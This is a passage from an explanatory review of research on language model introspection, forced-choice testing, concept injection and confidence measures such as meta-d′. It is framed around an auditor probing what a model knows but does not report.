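The actual share was at least 85 percent in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61 and 85 percent in humour, fiction and academic peer review. Some tasks in coding and mathematics had larger gaps than these averages suggest. Adding criteria or improving their wording did not close the gaps. Spangher and colleagues don't claim that the remainder is tacit knowledge, which people cannot put into words. They removed many misleading clues, such as the time of day a text was posted, but the trained model may have used others they missed.

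The transit model's list of what reviewers like could therefore be complete and honest and still predict their approvals less well than the model itself does. An auditor can test for this by ranking new plans using the model's stated criteria and comparing that ranking with the model's own.

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested how well models can pass concepts to one another in words. One model labelled texts according to a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. Another saw some of the labelled texts and wrote an instruction that might have produced the labels. The first model then followed this instruction on new texts, and the researchers checked whether its labels matched the original ones. Of 1,270 concepts, models could already pass on 321 about as well as simple rules that a computer can check. They got better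 at passing on another 884 as they became more capable, but their performance on the remaining 65 levelled off below that standard.

Many of these 65 concepts depended on social groups and identities, such as a comedian's persona or a community's private jokes. Adding examples to the sender's instructions barely helped, even though people often use examples when they can't describe something. But the difficulty may lie with the models, because people showed moderate to high agreement on 76 percent of the concepts the models struggled to pass on.

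## Does a forced choice bring out what a language model does not report?

G.Y. could often tell which way a spot had moved when he had to choose, even on trials where he denied seeing anything. Researchers can test a language model in a similar way by fixing the possible answers and comparing the probabilities the model gives them. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 percent when a statement is false and 1 percent when it is true. It will write "no" almost every time in both cases, but its probabilities depend on whether the statement is true.

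Researchers have compared the probabilities models assign with the answers they give, both for grammar, which models learn from ordinary text, and for concepts that researchers insert into a model's internal activity.

### One sentence pair, two measures

Linguists call two sentences that differ in a single feature a minimal pair. "Mary is sad" and "Mary are sad" are an example. One way to test a model on this pair is to compare the probabilities of the two sentences. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the tokens before it. Suppose that after "Mary" a model gives "is" a probability of 0.05 and "are" a probability of 0.0005, and that "sad" is equally likely to follow either. The correct sentence is then 100 times as probable, and in natural logarithms the difference is

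log P(Mary is sad) − log P(Mary are sad) = log 100 = 4.6.

Nobody has asked the model about grammar, so this is a performance measure.

The other way is to show the model both sentences, ask which is better English, and compare the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". Models often favour one position in a list, so researchers ask again with the order reversed. Suppose the model gives "1" a probability of 90 percent when the correct sentence comes first and 60 percent when it comes second. It favours "1" both times, so it is wrong the second time. But the average of the two log ratios in favour of the correct sentence is

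½ [log(0.9/0.1) + log(0.4/0.6)] = ½ (2.2 − 0.4) = 0.9.

This is above zero, so the model counts as preferring the correct sentence once the bias towards "1" has cancelled out. This is a report measure because the model has to judge the sentences, although it doesn't have to explain its judgement.

### Do the two measures agree?

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Siyuan Song and colleagues applied both measures to 1,048 minimal pairs in 21 open models, which ranged from 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights. Every model did better than chance on both measures, but the two measures often gave different results for the same pair. Agreement between them was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

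A model's stated choices could agree poorly with its own sentence probabilities even if it had some access to them. Song and colleagues therefore used a strict observer control. They tested whether a model's stated choices matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random starting point. The choices matched the model's own probabilities no better. The researchers repeated the test with a simpler task, choosing the next word of a text. Some of the texts were nonsense or random words, so that a shared correct answer could not make all the models agree. Again they found no advantage for a model's own probabilities.

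The models' stated judgements therefore contained information about English but no special information about the model making them. Similarly, people can learn a grammar rule from a textbook and recite it without noticing whether they follow it. However, this is a null result, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models might behave differently. Even within a single model, the correlation between stated preferences and sentence probabilities never exceeded 0.25, so a small advantage would have been hard to detect.

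### When asking works better

A model's sentence probabilities are not always a better measure of what it knows than its answers. In the same experiments, models with at least 70 billion weights were more accurate when asked than when judged by their sentence probabilities, while smaller models showed the opposite pattern.

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found a wider gap with sentences that differ only in emphasis. After the question "Who did Phil give a book to?", "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a natural answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is an odd one. Each sentence is natural after the right question, so a model has to use the context to choose between them. Pasternak tested 17 models on 282 such pairs, marking the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals and bold type.

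All 17 models scored above chance when judged by the probabilities they assigned to sentences. The small models did poorly when asked to choose. But the largest Gemma 4 model chose correctly 95.3 percent of the time with one wording of the question and 91.7 percent with another, well above its score from sentence probabilities.

Pasternak suggests that models seldom produce emphasis without being prompted, so the style of both sentences makes them improbable, which obscures the difference between them. In a forced choice, the question already contains the sentences. To test this explanation, Pasternak replaced the capitals and bold type with random symbols, which models are even less likely to produce. Accuracy fell on both measures, but generally further for sentence probabilities. Forced choice was significantly better in 5 of 34 combinations of model and question wording with ordinary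 emphasis, and in 12 of 34 with random symbols.

Pasternak also showed the models one sentence at a time and asked whether it was acceptable. The scoring compared the answers to the good and bad sentences, so a general bias toward "yes" or "no" cancelled out. The larger models still generally did worse on this test than on forced choice, and with random symbols the scores were close to chance. A strict criterion for answering "yes" can't explain these results. Pasternak's explanation is that seeing the sentences side by side makes it clear what to judge, though a better-worded question might also have helped.

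Pasternak compares sentence probabilities to a test of producing language and forced choice to a test of understanding it. On this view, neither is the standard for judging the other. If an auditor finds no sign of knowledge in the probabilities a model gives to two plans, it is still worth asking the model to choose between them.

### Planting a concept

With grammar, researchers have to infer what a model knows from one measure before they can check the other. Concept injection, the method that Lederman and Mahowald used, avoids this problem because the researchers supply the information themselves. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, describes the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He recorded a model's internal activity when someone asked it to talk about a word, such as "bread", and subtracted its average activity for other words. This leaves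 a pattern v that represents the concept. Adding the pattern to the model's activity h at one layer gives

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the injection. Lindsey told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one.

A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it noticed something before it wrote the concept's name, and identified the concept correctly. A model that wrote the name first might have worked out the answer by reading its own output. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials. None of Anthropic's released models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials without an injection.

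Some of the failures look like dissociations. After Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model wrote that it detected nothing and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept influenced the model's answer even though the model reported no injected concept. The other failures are harder to interpret because a written "no" doesn't show whether the injection affected the answer.

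### Reading the probability of "yes"

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. They also ruled out some other ways the model could reach the right answer. A language model stores intermediate results from earlier tokens and reuses them when it processes later ones. The researchers injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a first exchange, whose text they had fixed in advance. They then removed the injection and asked whether the model had detected one. The conversation was identical with and without an injection, and the injection was no longer active when the model answered, so any difference in its answers had to come from the stored results.

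With no background information, the injection made almost no difference. The researchers then added the summary of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how information about earlier internal states could reach later tokens. The table shows the average probability of "yes" across nine concepts. Accuracy is the average of the "yes" rate with an injection and the "no" rate without one, so guessing gives 50 percent.

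| Background | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% | 50.1% |
| Explanatory document | 0.8% | 39.9% | 69.6% |

The document did more than relax the model's criterion for answering "yes". The document's claim that the model can introspect could have made it readier to answer "yes", but that alone should have raised false alarms along with hits, and false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The d′ calculated from these rates rose from about 0.1 to about 2.

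It isn't clear, however, what the document contributed. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 combinations of question and background text. When the question said that they had injected a concept, the explanatory document helped more than any other text. When they asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", accuracy was 68 percent with no document and highest, at 84 percent, with meaningless filler text in Latin. The vague question may also be easier because, if the injection makes a concept prominent, a model can say so without recognising that anyone has interfered.

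The researchers also tested whether the model could identify the concept. They gave it a numbered list of the nine concepts and a "no injection" option, shuffled the list several times, and compared the probabilities of the numbers. They left "no injection" out of the calculation, which turned the test into a forced choice. They took the probabilities from layer 62 rather than from the model's output, using the logit lens. This method takes the network's last step, which turns internal activity into token probabilities, and applies it to an earlier layer.

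With the explanatory document, the correct concept received about 30 percent of the probability on average, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Results varied widely by concept. "Programming" received 99.7 percent when it was injected, but it also received 43 percent across all trials. "Love" is better evidence, because it received 39 percent when it was injected and only 5 percent overall. "Cats" and "bread" received less than 1 percent even when they were injected.

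Mutual information is a less misleading summary. It measures how much the model's answer reduces uncertainty about the injected concept, so a model that always gave the same answer would score zero. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts with certainty takes log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. The model's choices provided 0.61 bits without the document, 1.05 bits with it, and 1.66 bits under the best of the 24 combinations.

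The logit lens also showed a difference between trials with and without an injection, which appeared around layer 48 and was largest between layers 58 and 62. In those layers, the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100 percent. The probability then fell sharply in the last two or three layers, so most of the difference was not visible in the output. However, a reading from an intermediate layer is not an answer the model has given, and it doesn't show that the model recognises what the researchers did.

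### Does injection push every answer towards "yes"?

An injection might make a model say "yes" to anything. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detecting the Disturbance* with Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. They measured how far an injection moved the balance between "yes" and "no" from the model's usual preference for "no". By this measure, the model appeared to detect the strongest injections into its first layer with 97.3 percent accuracy.

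They then made the same injections but asked unrelated questions, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment, and the answers moved just as far. In the example with 97.3 percent accuracy, the log odds of "yes" rose by 3.19 for the question about the injection and by 3.22 for the unrelated questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. The model's apparent success came entirely from a general push towards "yes". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a similar finding by Godet in another model, Mistral-22B.

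This does not refute Lindsey's results with Claude Opus 4.1, because he also asked unrelated questions and found no increase in "yes" answers. In Qwen, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that answers to questions with an obvious factual answer shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, and that random patterns of the same size as the concepts had almost no effect on average.

But obvious questions are a weak control when researchers measure the change in percentage points. With the explanatory document, the injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 80. If the chance of "yes" on an obvious question starts at one in 100,000, the same multiplication raises it to only 0.08 percent, which looks like no effect. It would raise a 50 percent chance to about 99 percent, so uncertain questions make a better control. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked several questions of opinion or definition,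 such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The answers moved by at most 8 percentage points, which is good evidence that the injection did not raise the odds of "yes" equally on every question, provided that the individual answers started near 50 percent.

Questions that the model tended to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids (they don't), are more of a problem. After an injection, the probability of "yes" to these questions rose by as much as 25.8 points. The probability of "yes" to the injection question rose by 39.1 points with the explanatory document, but with several other background texts it shifted less than the probability for the confusing questions. Injection may therefore affect answers the model is unsure of, and its answer to a question about its own internal activity could well be one of them.

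The explanatory document also failed to help a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Its accuracy fell from 75.2 percent without the document to 37.9 percent with it, mainly because the model said "yes" on 97 percent of trials with no injection. These figures imply that it said "yes" on only about 73 percent of trials with an injection. The answers still depended on the injection, but in the wrong direction, so an auditor who believed them would have done worse than by guessing. By contrast, Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6 percent accuracy with the document, and other texts worked about as well.

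### Asking where instead of whether

A general bias towards answering "yes" doesn't help a model choose between sentences, so Hahami and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which sentence it was. They injected the concept at each of the ten positions in turn, so that a preference for a position or a sentence could not raise the score. The model was right up to 88 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. In another test, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger, then swapped the strengths and asked again. Accuracy reached 83 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

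The same small model had shown no real ability to detect an injection when asked a yes/no question. As with G.Y.'s static targets, some information could guide a choice but did not show up in a detection test. The result held only for injections in the first few layers; with later injections, both scores fell to about chance. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the network needs many further layers to turn a disturbance into an answer, and that the disturbance fades in the meantime.

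*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) extends the finding to small models from three developers. All three located an injected concept among ten positions better than chance, even when the researchers shuffled the position labels. When the researchers wrote the concept's name at one of the positions instead of injecting the concept, the models seldom picked that position, so they were not just picking out a word that stood out.

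Choosing the right sentence shows that the injection affected the answer, but it does not show what the model detected. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials with no injection, in which the wording of the prompt pushed a model towards a concept. Four open models often called these trials injections, even when the instructions told them to distinguish the two. A "yes" may therefore mean only that something is unusual. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that a change in wording also changes internal activity, so a model might detect the change and mistake its source. They did not test whether Qwen could tell an injection from a change in wording.

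This disagreement matters to an auditor who wants a model to warn people that someone has tampered with it. It matters less to an auditor who wants to know whether a piece of information can affect the model's answers, because both sides accept that it can.

### A default answer of "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses experiments with Gemma3-27B to propose why models usually deny an injection even if information about it is present. The researchers divided the network's activity into features, which are patterns that tend to occur in response to particular kinds of text. They found a group of "gate" features that push the answer towards "no" and are typically most active when there is no injection. An injection activates many other features, each of which weakens the gates a little. If the gates weaken enough, the model can answer "yes".

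To test this, the researchers injected concepts but reset the gates to their levels without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. In another test, they prevented the model from denying the injection by starting its reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, which the model had to complete by naming the concept. Here, resetting the gates reduced correct names only from 57.7 to 46.2 percent.

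The default "no" therefore hides much less when a model has to name something than when it can deny everything. But naming is weaker evidence of recognition than it appears, because injecting "bread" can directly make the word "bread" more probable. The shuffled lists that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used avoid this problem, since the model answers with a number and the number for "bread" changes with each shuffle.

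The tendency to say "no" may come partly from training models to refuse requests. When the researchers removed a pattern of activity associated with refusals, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 percent. Post-training seems to have produced both this tendency and the ability to answer correctly. Before post-training, the same model claimed to detect an injection on about 40 percent of trials whether or not there was one. In a second model, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training, a difference between trials with and without an injection first appeared after training on pairs of better and worse replies.

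Pearson-Vogel and colleagues consider this mechanism a plausible explanation for the weakening they found in the last layers of Qwen, but nobody has shown that it is correct. They also suggest that a model may answer "no" by default because the question is unlike anything in its training.

### Which forced choices an auditor can use

Forced choice can be used with language models, but it needs more controls than it does with people. One control is to check whether the answer can be worked out from the text of the question. If it can, a correct choice doesn't show that the model has access to its internal states. Singh and colleagues found this problem when they re-examined an experiment in which a model had to sort texts into two groups that researchers had defined by the model's internal activity. The task seemed to require access to that activity, but a simple classifier that saw only the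 network's initial encoding of the words sorted the texts just as well.

The table lists the main designs, what can distort each one, and how to check for it.

| Design | What can distort the result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the probabilities of two texts | An unusual style makes both improbable | Also ask the model to choose between them |
| Choose between two texts | A preferred position, or a text that looks better in any context | Reverse the order, and repeat without the context |
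| Answer "yes" or "no" | A general push towards one answer | Include cases where "yes" is wrong, and unrelated questions with uncertain answers |
| Pick a position or a concept from a list | A favourite answer, or clues in the wording | Use every option as the correct answer, shuffle the labels, and test a classifier that sees only the text |

If the transit model can answer questions in words, an auditor can show it two plans and ask which one a tired reviewer is more likely to approve. The auditor should repeat each question with the plans in reverse order, and give the same pairs to a closely related model that was not trained on reviewers' decisions. If the related model chooses equally well, the answers may reflect common knowledge about plans or people. If the transit model does better, its training has probably taught it something about these reviewers, even if it answers no when asked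 directly whether it knows anything about them.

A failure to choose correctly is harder to interpret. Qwen's accuracy ranged from 42 to 84 percent depending on the wording, although the injected concepts were the same. An auditor therefore has to try several wordings, but the best of many results will look better than chance even if the model has no information about the concepts. One solution is to choose the wording by testing it on planted concepts, where the auditor knows the correct answers, and then use it unchanged for the real questions. The auditor would have to do this separately for each model, since the document that helped Qwen choose correctly led Llama to wrong answers. Even then, a wording that reveals a concept injected a moment ago might not reveal what a model learned over months of training.

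## What can confidence ratings show, in people and in language models?

Forced choices show that a subject has information, but not whether the subject can tell informed answers from lucky ones. Psychologists test this by asking people after each answer how confident they are. Someone who usually picks the legal string but calls every choice a guess seems to have knowledge they are unaware of.

Critics of implicit learning wanted a stricter test, in which knowledge of letter pairs counts as unconscious only if people do no better than chance on direct questions about the pairs. People rarely do that badly. Dienes and Berry (1997), in *Implicit learning: Below the subjective threshold*, replied that what people believe about their own answers may be closer to the everyday meaning of "unconscious". In their terms, which came from perception research, people are below the objective threshold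 when they perform at chance, and below the subjective threshold when they do better than chance but think they are at chance.

### Two criteria

Researchers commonly use two criteria to decide whether knowledge lies below the subjective threshold. Under the guessing criterion, knowledge counts as implicit if people score above chance on the trials they call guesses. Under the zero-correlation criterion, it counts as implicit if they are no more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

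The table gives invented results for a volunteer who judged 100 strings, half of them legal.

| Rating | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Guess" | 24 | 16 | 60% |
| "Fairly sure" | 42 | 18 | 70% |

The volunteer was right on 60 percent of the supposed guesses, which suggests implicit knowledge under the guessing criterion. But the volunteer was "fairly sure" of 64 percent of the correct answers (42 of 66) and only 53 percent of the wrong ones (18 of 34). Confidence was therefore somewhat related to accuracy, so the zero-correlation criterion is not met. Dienes describes this mixture of conscious and unconscious knowledge as typical. If both rows had shown 66 percent accuracy, the results would have met both criteria for implicit knowledge.

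One volunteer's results would not be enough to show either pattern. A coin lands heads at least 24 times in 40 tosses about 13 percent of the time, so the successful guesses could be luck. With the zero-correlation criterion, a researcher running a small experiment can easily miss a real correlation and wrongly conclude that the knowledge is implicit.

### Knowing that and knowing why

English speakers are sure that "Mary are sad" is wrong, even if they can't state the rule. In 2005, Zoltan Dienes and Ryan Scott drew a similar distinction for letter strings, between judgement knowledge (that a string is legal) and structural knowledge (of the patterns that make it legal, such as which letters go together). A confidence rating can show only whether people are aware of their judgement knowledge.

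Dienes and Scott therefore also asked people what each answer was based on. The table shows how to interpret the replies when the answers are more accurate than chance.

| Stated basis | Aware of knowing that the string is legal? | Aware of knowing why? |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | No | No |
| Intuition | Yes | No |
| Rule or memory | Yes | Yes |

Someone with accurate intuitions can be confident and correct about a string without being able to describe the grammar. People's confidence can therefore correlate highly with their accuracy even when they have no idea why they answered as they did. Similarly, a language model's confidence might track its accuracy perfectly even if the model could not describe what its answers depended on. Asking a model for the basis of an answer is less informative than asking a person, since the model may write "intuition" or "a rule" because people do. An observer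 control would help check for this.

### What counts as a guess?

The main objection to the guessing criterion is that people use the word "guess" differently. A cautious volunteer might call any answer a guess if it seems less than 75 percent likely to be right. These "guesses" would be right more often than chance, but the volunteer would have known that. This problem of the criterion also makes it hard to interpret G.Y.'s denials.

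Defenders reply that the labels distinguish kinds of knowledge that behave differently. Dienes and Scott found that telling people to look for rules improved their conscious structural knowledge, and that a distracting second task then harmed it. Unconscious structural knowledge did not show the same pattern. This is evidence for two kinds of knowledge, though weak and strong versions of a single kind might also respond differently to distraction.

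The zero-correlation criterion is less vulnerable to differences in labelling. If people's confidence tracks their accuracy, the answers they rate above a given level should be more accurate than those below it, wherever they set that level. But the method fails when someone gives every answer the same rating, because there is no variation to correlate with accuracy. Volunteers seldom do this, but some language models come close to doing so.

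### Betting on an answer

In 2007 Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey asked people to bet money instead of rating their confidence. After each decision, people placed a high or low bet that it was correct, winning the stake if right and losing it if wrong. The participants included G.Y., who was tested in his blind field, and volunteers who judged letter strings. People often bet low after correct decisions, although a high bet would have earned them more. Persaud and his colleagues concluded that people had not known they were right in those cases, and proposed betting as an objective measure of awareness.

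However, a low bet can also reflect a dislike of losing. If p is a person's chance of being right and s is the stake, the average winnings are

ps − (1 − p)s = (2p − 1)s.

This is positive whenever p is above one half, so someone who wants to maximise winnings should bet high on even a slight advantage. But suppose that losing a pound feels twice as bad as winning a pound feels good. The value of the bet then becomes

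ps − 2(1 − p)s = (3p − 2)s,

which is positive only when p is above two-thirds. Someone who correctly believes they have a 60 percent chance of being right will make the low bet. Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher raised this objection in 2008.

In 2010, Dienes and Anil Seth let people bet either on their own answer or on a random draw, with nothing to lose if the bet failed. Anyone who thought their answer had a better chance than the draw should have bet on it, however much they disliked losing. Even when people were as willing to bet on the draw as on their own answer, their answers were more accurate than chance. This supports the guessing criterion without relying on the word "guess". Dienes and Seth also found that ordinary betting was no more sensitive to conscious knowledge than asking people how confident they were.

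Christopher Ackerman's Delegate Game similarly tests language models by letting them answer a question or pass it to a teammate. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) summarises his 2025 results as evidence of limited, context-dependent ability. A betting test for models would probably need a no-loss version too. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) told three models that one of two answers carried a high risk if wrong. GPT-5's response criterion shifted against the risky answer in every task, ending at least 0.6 standard deviations from neutral. A model's bets might therefore reflect how it responds to mentions of risk rather than how likely it is to be right.

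### Confidence as a detector

Signal detection theory also applies to confidence. Psychologists call distinguishing legal strings from illegal ones a type 1 task, and distinguishing one's own correct answers from one's errors a type 2 task. In a type 2 analysis, a hit is a confident correct answer and a false alarm is a confident wrong one.

With several levels of confidence, one can draw the line between "confident" and "not confident" in several places. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each place gives the type 2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The area is 0.5 if the ratings are uninformative and 1 if they separate correct answers from wrong ones perfectly. For the volunteer in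 the table, it is only 0.55.

The area depends on the difficulty of the task as well as on the quality of a person's self-assessment. An ideal observer bases both answers and confidence on the same evidence, and is more confident the further the evidence lies from the criterion. If this observer is unbiased, the area is 0.66 when d′ is 1 and 0.80 when the task is easier and d′ is 2, even though the observer uses the evidence equally well in both cases.

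Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced meta-d′ in 2012 to correct for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings actually observed. Dividing it by the real d′ gives the ratio

meta-d′ / d′,

which is 1 if confidence uses all the information behind the answers and 0 if it uses none. The ratio can exceed 1 if more information arrives between the answer and the rating.

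We can show what a low ratio means with an unbiased observer who has a d′ of 2, is right 84 percent of the time, and calls half of all answers "sure".

| Ratio | Accuracy when "sure" | Accuracy when "unsure" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 78% |
| 0 | 84% | 84% |

At a ratio of 0.5, the observer has the same knowledge as an ideal observer but is worse at saying which answers to trust. Of the "sure" answers, 9 percent are wrong, compared with 4 percent at a ratio of 1. The "unsure" answers are also more often correct, so low confidence is a poorer sign of ignorance.

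This kind of sensitivity differs from calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, imagines a model that gives every answer a confidence rating of 90 percent and is right 90 percent of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help identify which answers are wrong.

### Ratios for language models

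Servajean and Servajean measured the ratio in GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a piece of text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been removed. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each task used 10,000 to 20,000 sentences, far more than is usual in experiments with people.

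The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models could distinguish their correct answers from their errors to a useful extent, but none used all the available information. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the ratio did not differ significantly between tasks, while the area under the type 2 curve rose and fell with d′. In one comparison, the two measures ranked DeepSeek and Mistral differently. DeepSeek had the larger area on the positive-or-negative task, consistent with its higher d′, and Mistral had the higher ratio on the speech-or-writing task.

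Cacioli points out that the ratio makes sense only for a choice between two alternatives. A model answering "Who wrote this book?" can give any name, so there is no ordinary d′ to put in the denominator. Some researchers treat "correct" and "wrong" as the two alternatives instead. But they then calculate d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces the ratio towards 1 however well or badly the model's confidence tracks its accuracy.

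For open questions, Cacioli uses the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

information that confidence gives about correctness / total uncertainty about correctness.

He applied this to the token probabilities of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. On a set of trivia questions, the share was 30 percent for Llama-3-8B-Base and 15 percent for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, even though Gemma answered more questions correctly (63 percent, compared with 48 percent for Llama). Keeping only the half of the answers with the highest token probabilities raised Llama's accuracy by 26 percentage points and Gemma's by 17.

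Earlier versions of the paper reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. Cacioli withdrew this claim after finding that the automatic marking had missed 53 percent of one model's correct answers and 26 percent of another's, mainly when the answer appeared inside a longer sentence. In the corrected results for the trivia questions, the models' ranking by accuracy was still nearly the reverse of their ranking by how informative their confidence was, but the two rankings were unrelated on a second set of questions. He warns that some marking errors remain. Such errors can look like differences in how informative the models' confidence is.

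### Two signals that disagree

A volunteer in a grammar experiment gives one confidence rating, but researchers can measure a language model's confidence in at least two ways, by the rating it writes and by the probability it assigns to its answer. They can also ask it the same question several times and see how much the answers differ in meaning.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probability in 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The eight tasks had fixed sets of answers, such as grammar judgments and multiple-choice questions. Across individual questions, the average correlation between the two measures was only 0.135. When Zhang and colleagues averaged each model's results for a task before calculating the correlation, it was 0.48. Averaging thus makes the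 two measures appear to agree much more closely than a user would find on individual answers.

Models post-trained to follow instructions tended to state higher confidence than versions without this training. Their stated confidence was also further from their actual accuracy, with an average gap of about 29 percentage points, compared with 19 for the others. Their token probabilities were often close to 1 as well, and two measures that barely vary can't correlate strongly. Criticism or approval in the prompt raised stated confidence without making it agree better with token probability.

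The problem is worse in some small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-trained models with 3 to 9 billion weights state nearly maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above token probability for the same answers. Someone who read only these written ratings would have little chance of finding the errors, even where token probability gave some warning.

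But token probability is not always the better measure. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), models translated texts and rated their confidence in individual words. The ratings were about as good as measures based on token probability at detecting translation errors, or better, depending on the model. The two kinds of measure did not correlate significantly, so each may have detected errors that the other missed. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the choice of comparison method can change which measure looks better, even when the answers are the same.

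Unusual wording can lower the token probability of a correct answer, so a disagreement between token probabilities and a model's confidence ratings doesn't prove that the model has accurate hidden confidence and misreports it. To show that the ratings leave out information about the model's accuracy, researchers have to compare both measures with whether the answers are right.

### The scale makes a difference

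Language models also use a few numbers much more often than others. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most frequent ratings made up at least 78 percent of all its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68 percent of questions, and 79 percent of those answers were correct.

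The results depended on the rating scale. Every model's confidence separated correct from wrong answers better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 5. GPT-5.2's meta-d′ was 1.92 on the scale from 0 to 20, 1.84 from 0 to 100, and 1.38 from 60 to 100, although its knowledge of the subjects was the same throughout. When the scale ran from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave ratings well outside it 21 percent of the time.

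Dai and Wang also report ratios, including a fall from 0.92 to 0.69 for GPT-5.2 when the scale started at 60. These ratios don't have their usual meaning, because the calculation takes d′ from the confidence ratings themselves, the step that Cacioli criticises. The fall in meta-d′ may also come partly from the analysis. Dai and Wang converted all scales to run from 0 to 1 and, in one of their two analyses, counted ratings above 0.9 as high. A rating of 95 becomes 0.95 on the ordinary scale but 0.875 on the scale from 60 to 100. If a model kept writing "95", its rating would therefore be counted as high on the first scale and low on the second.

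Training can have a larger effect than the choice of scale. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), ten models estimated their chance of answering each question correctly before attempting it. Their estimates were essentially unrelated to their accuracy, so their knowledge would have counted as implicit under the zero-correlation criterion. Further training substantially improved all ten models' estimates. The training and test questions covered different topics, so the models had not simply memorised which topics they were bad at. But they may have learned to recognise difficult questions, which is not necessarily the same as learning to report something about themselves.

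### Accurate confidence without self-monitoring

A model's confidence could be accurate because it tracks how difficult questions look. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) notes that lower confidence on such questions can be useful without reflecting any self-knowledge. Similarly, a student who has never seen a classmate's work can predict that the classmate will find the last question on an exam hardest. Meta-d′ does not correct for apparent difficulty, because it measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, not where the confidence comes from.

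Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested for self-knowledge by comparing models with one another. They asked 20 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, whether they could answer particular questions, and then had them try. If the models knew their own strengths, a model that said "yes" should have done better than one that said "no" to the same question. The difference was tiny, and it disappeared when Moran and Whiting allowed for the models' overall accuracy. On factual questions, the models mostly agreed about what was difficult and differed in how readily they said "yes", which signal detection theory would describe as a difference in criterion rather than in self-knowledge.

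The reasoning models solved the mathematics problems while deciding whether they could, so mathematics was not a clear exception. This approach was sensible, but the results show only that the models could do the mathematics.

A yes/no answer may also miss self-knowledge that a finer scale would show. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering "yes" or "no". On three of the six sets of questions, a simple classifier using surface features of this text predicted success better than the models' yes/no answers did. The text therefore contained information about accuracy that the yes/no answers lacked, though this information may have been about the questions rather than the models.

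Singh and colleagues had used a simple classifier to match a model's sorting of texts. They did the same for a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues of whether models can monitor their beliefs. In the test, a model read a false claim, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and predicted which of three categories described how strongly its own internal activity favoured the true answer. Llama 3-70B was right 46 percent of the time, while a classifier given only the initial encoding of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50 percent of the time.

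They also argue that a model could pass a better-controlled test without monitoring itself. All of a network's answers depend on its internal activity, even its judgement of whether a film review is positive, which nobody would call introspection. Self-monitoring in their strong sense requires a second process that represents what the answering process is doing. This second process should be able to fail separately, leaving the answer correct but the confidence wrong. A low meta-d′ ratio fits this description, but so does a model that habitually writes "95". Singh and colleagues conclude that researchers need evidence from inside the network as well as from its answers.

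### What a low ratio would tell an auditor

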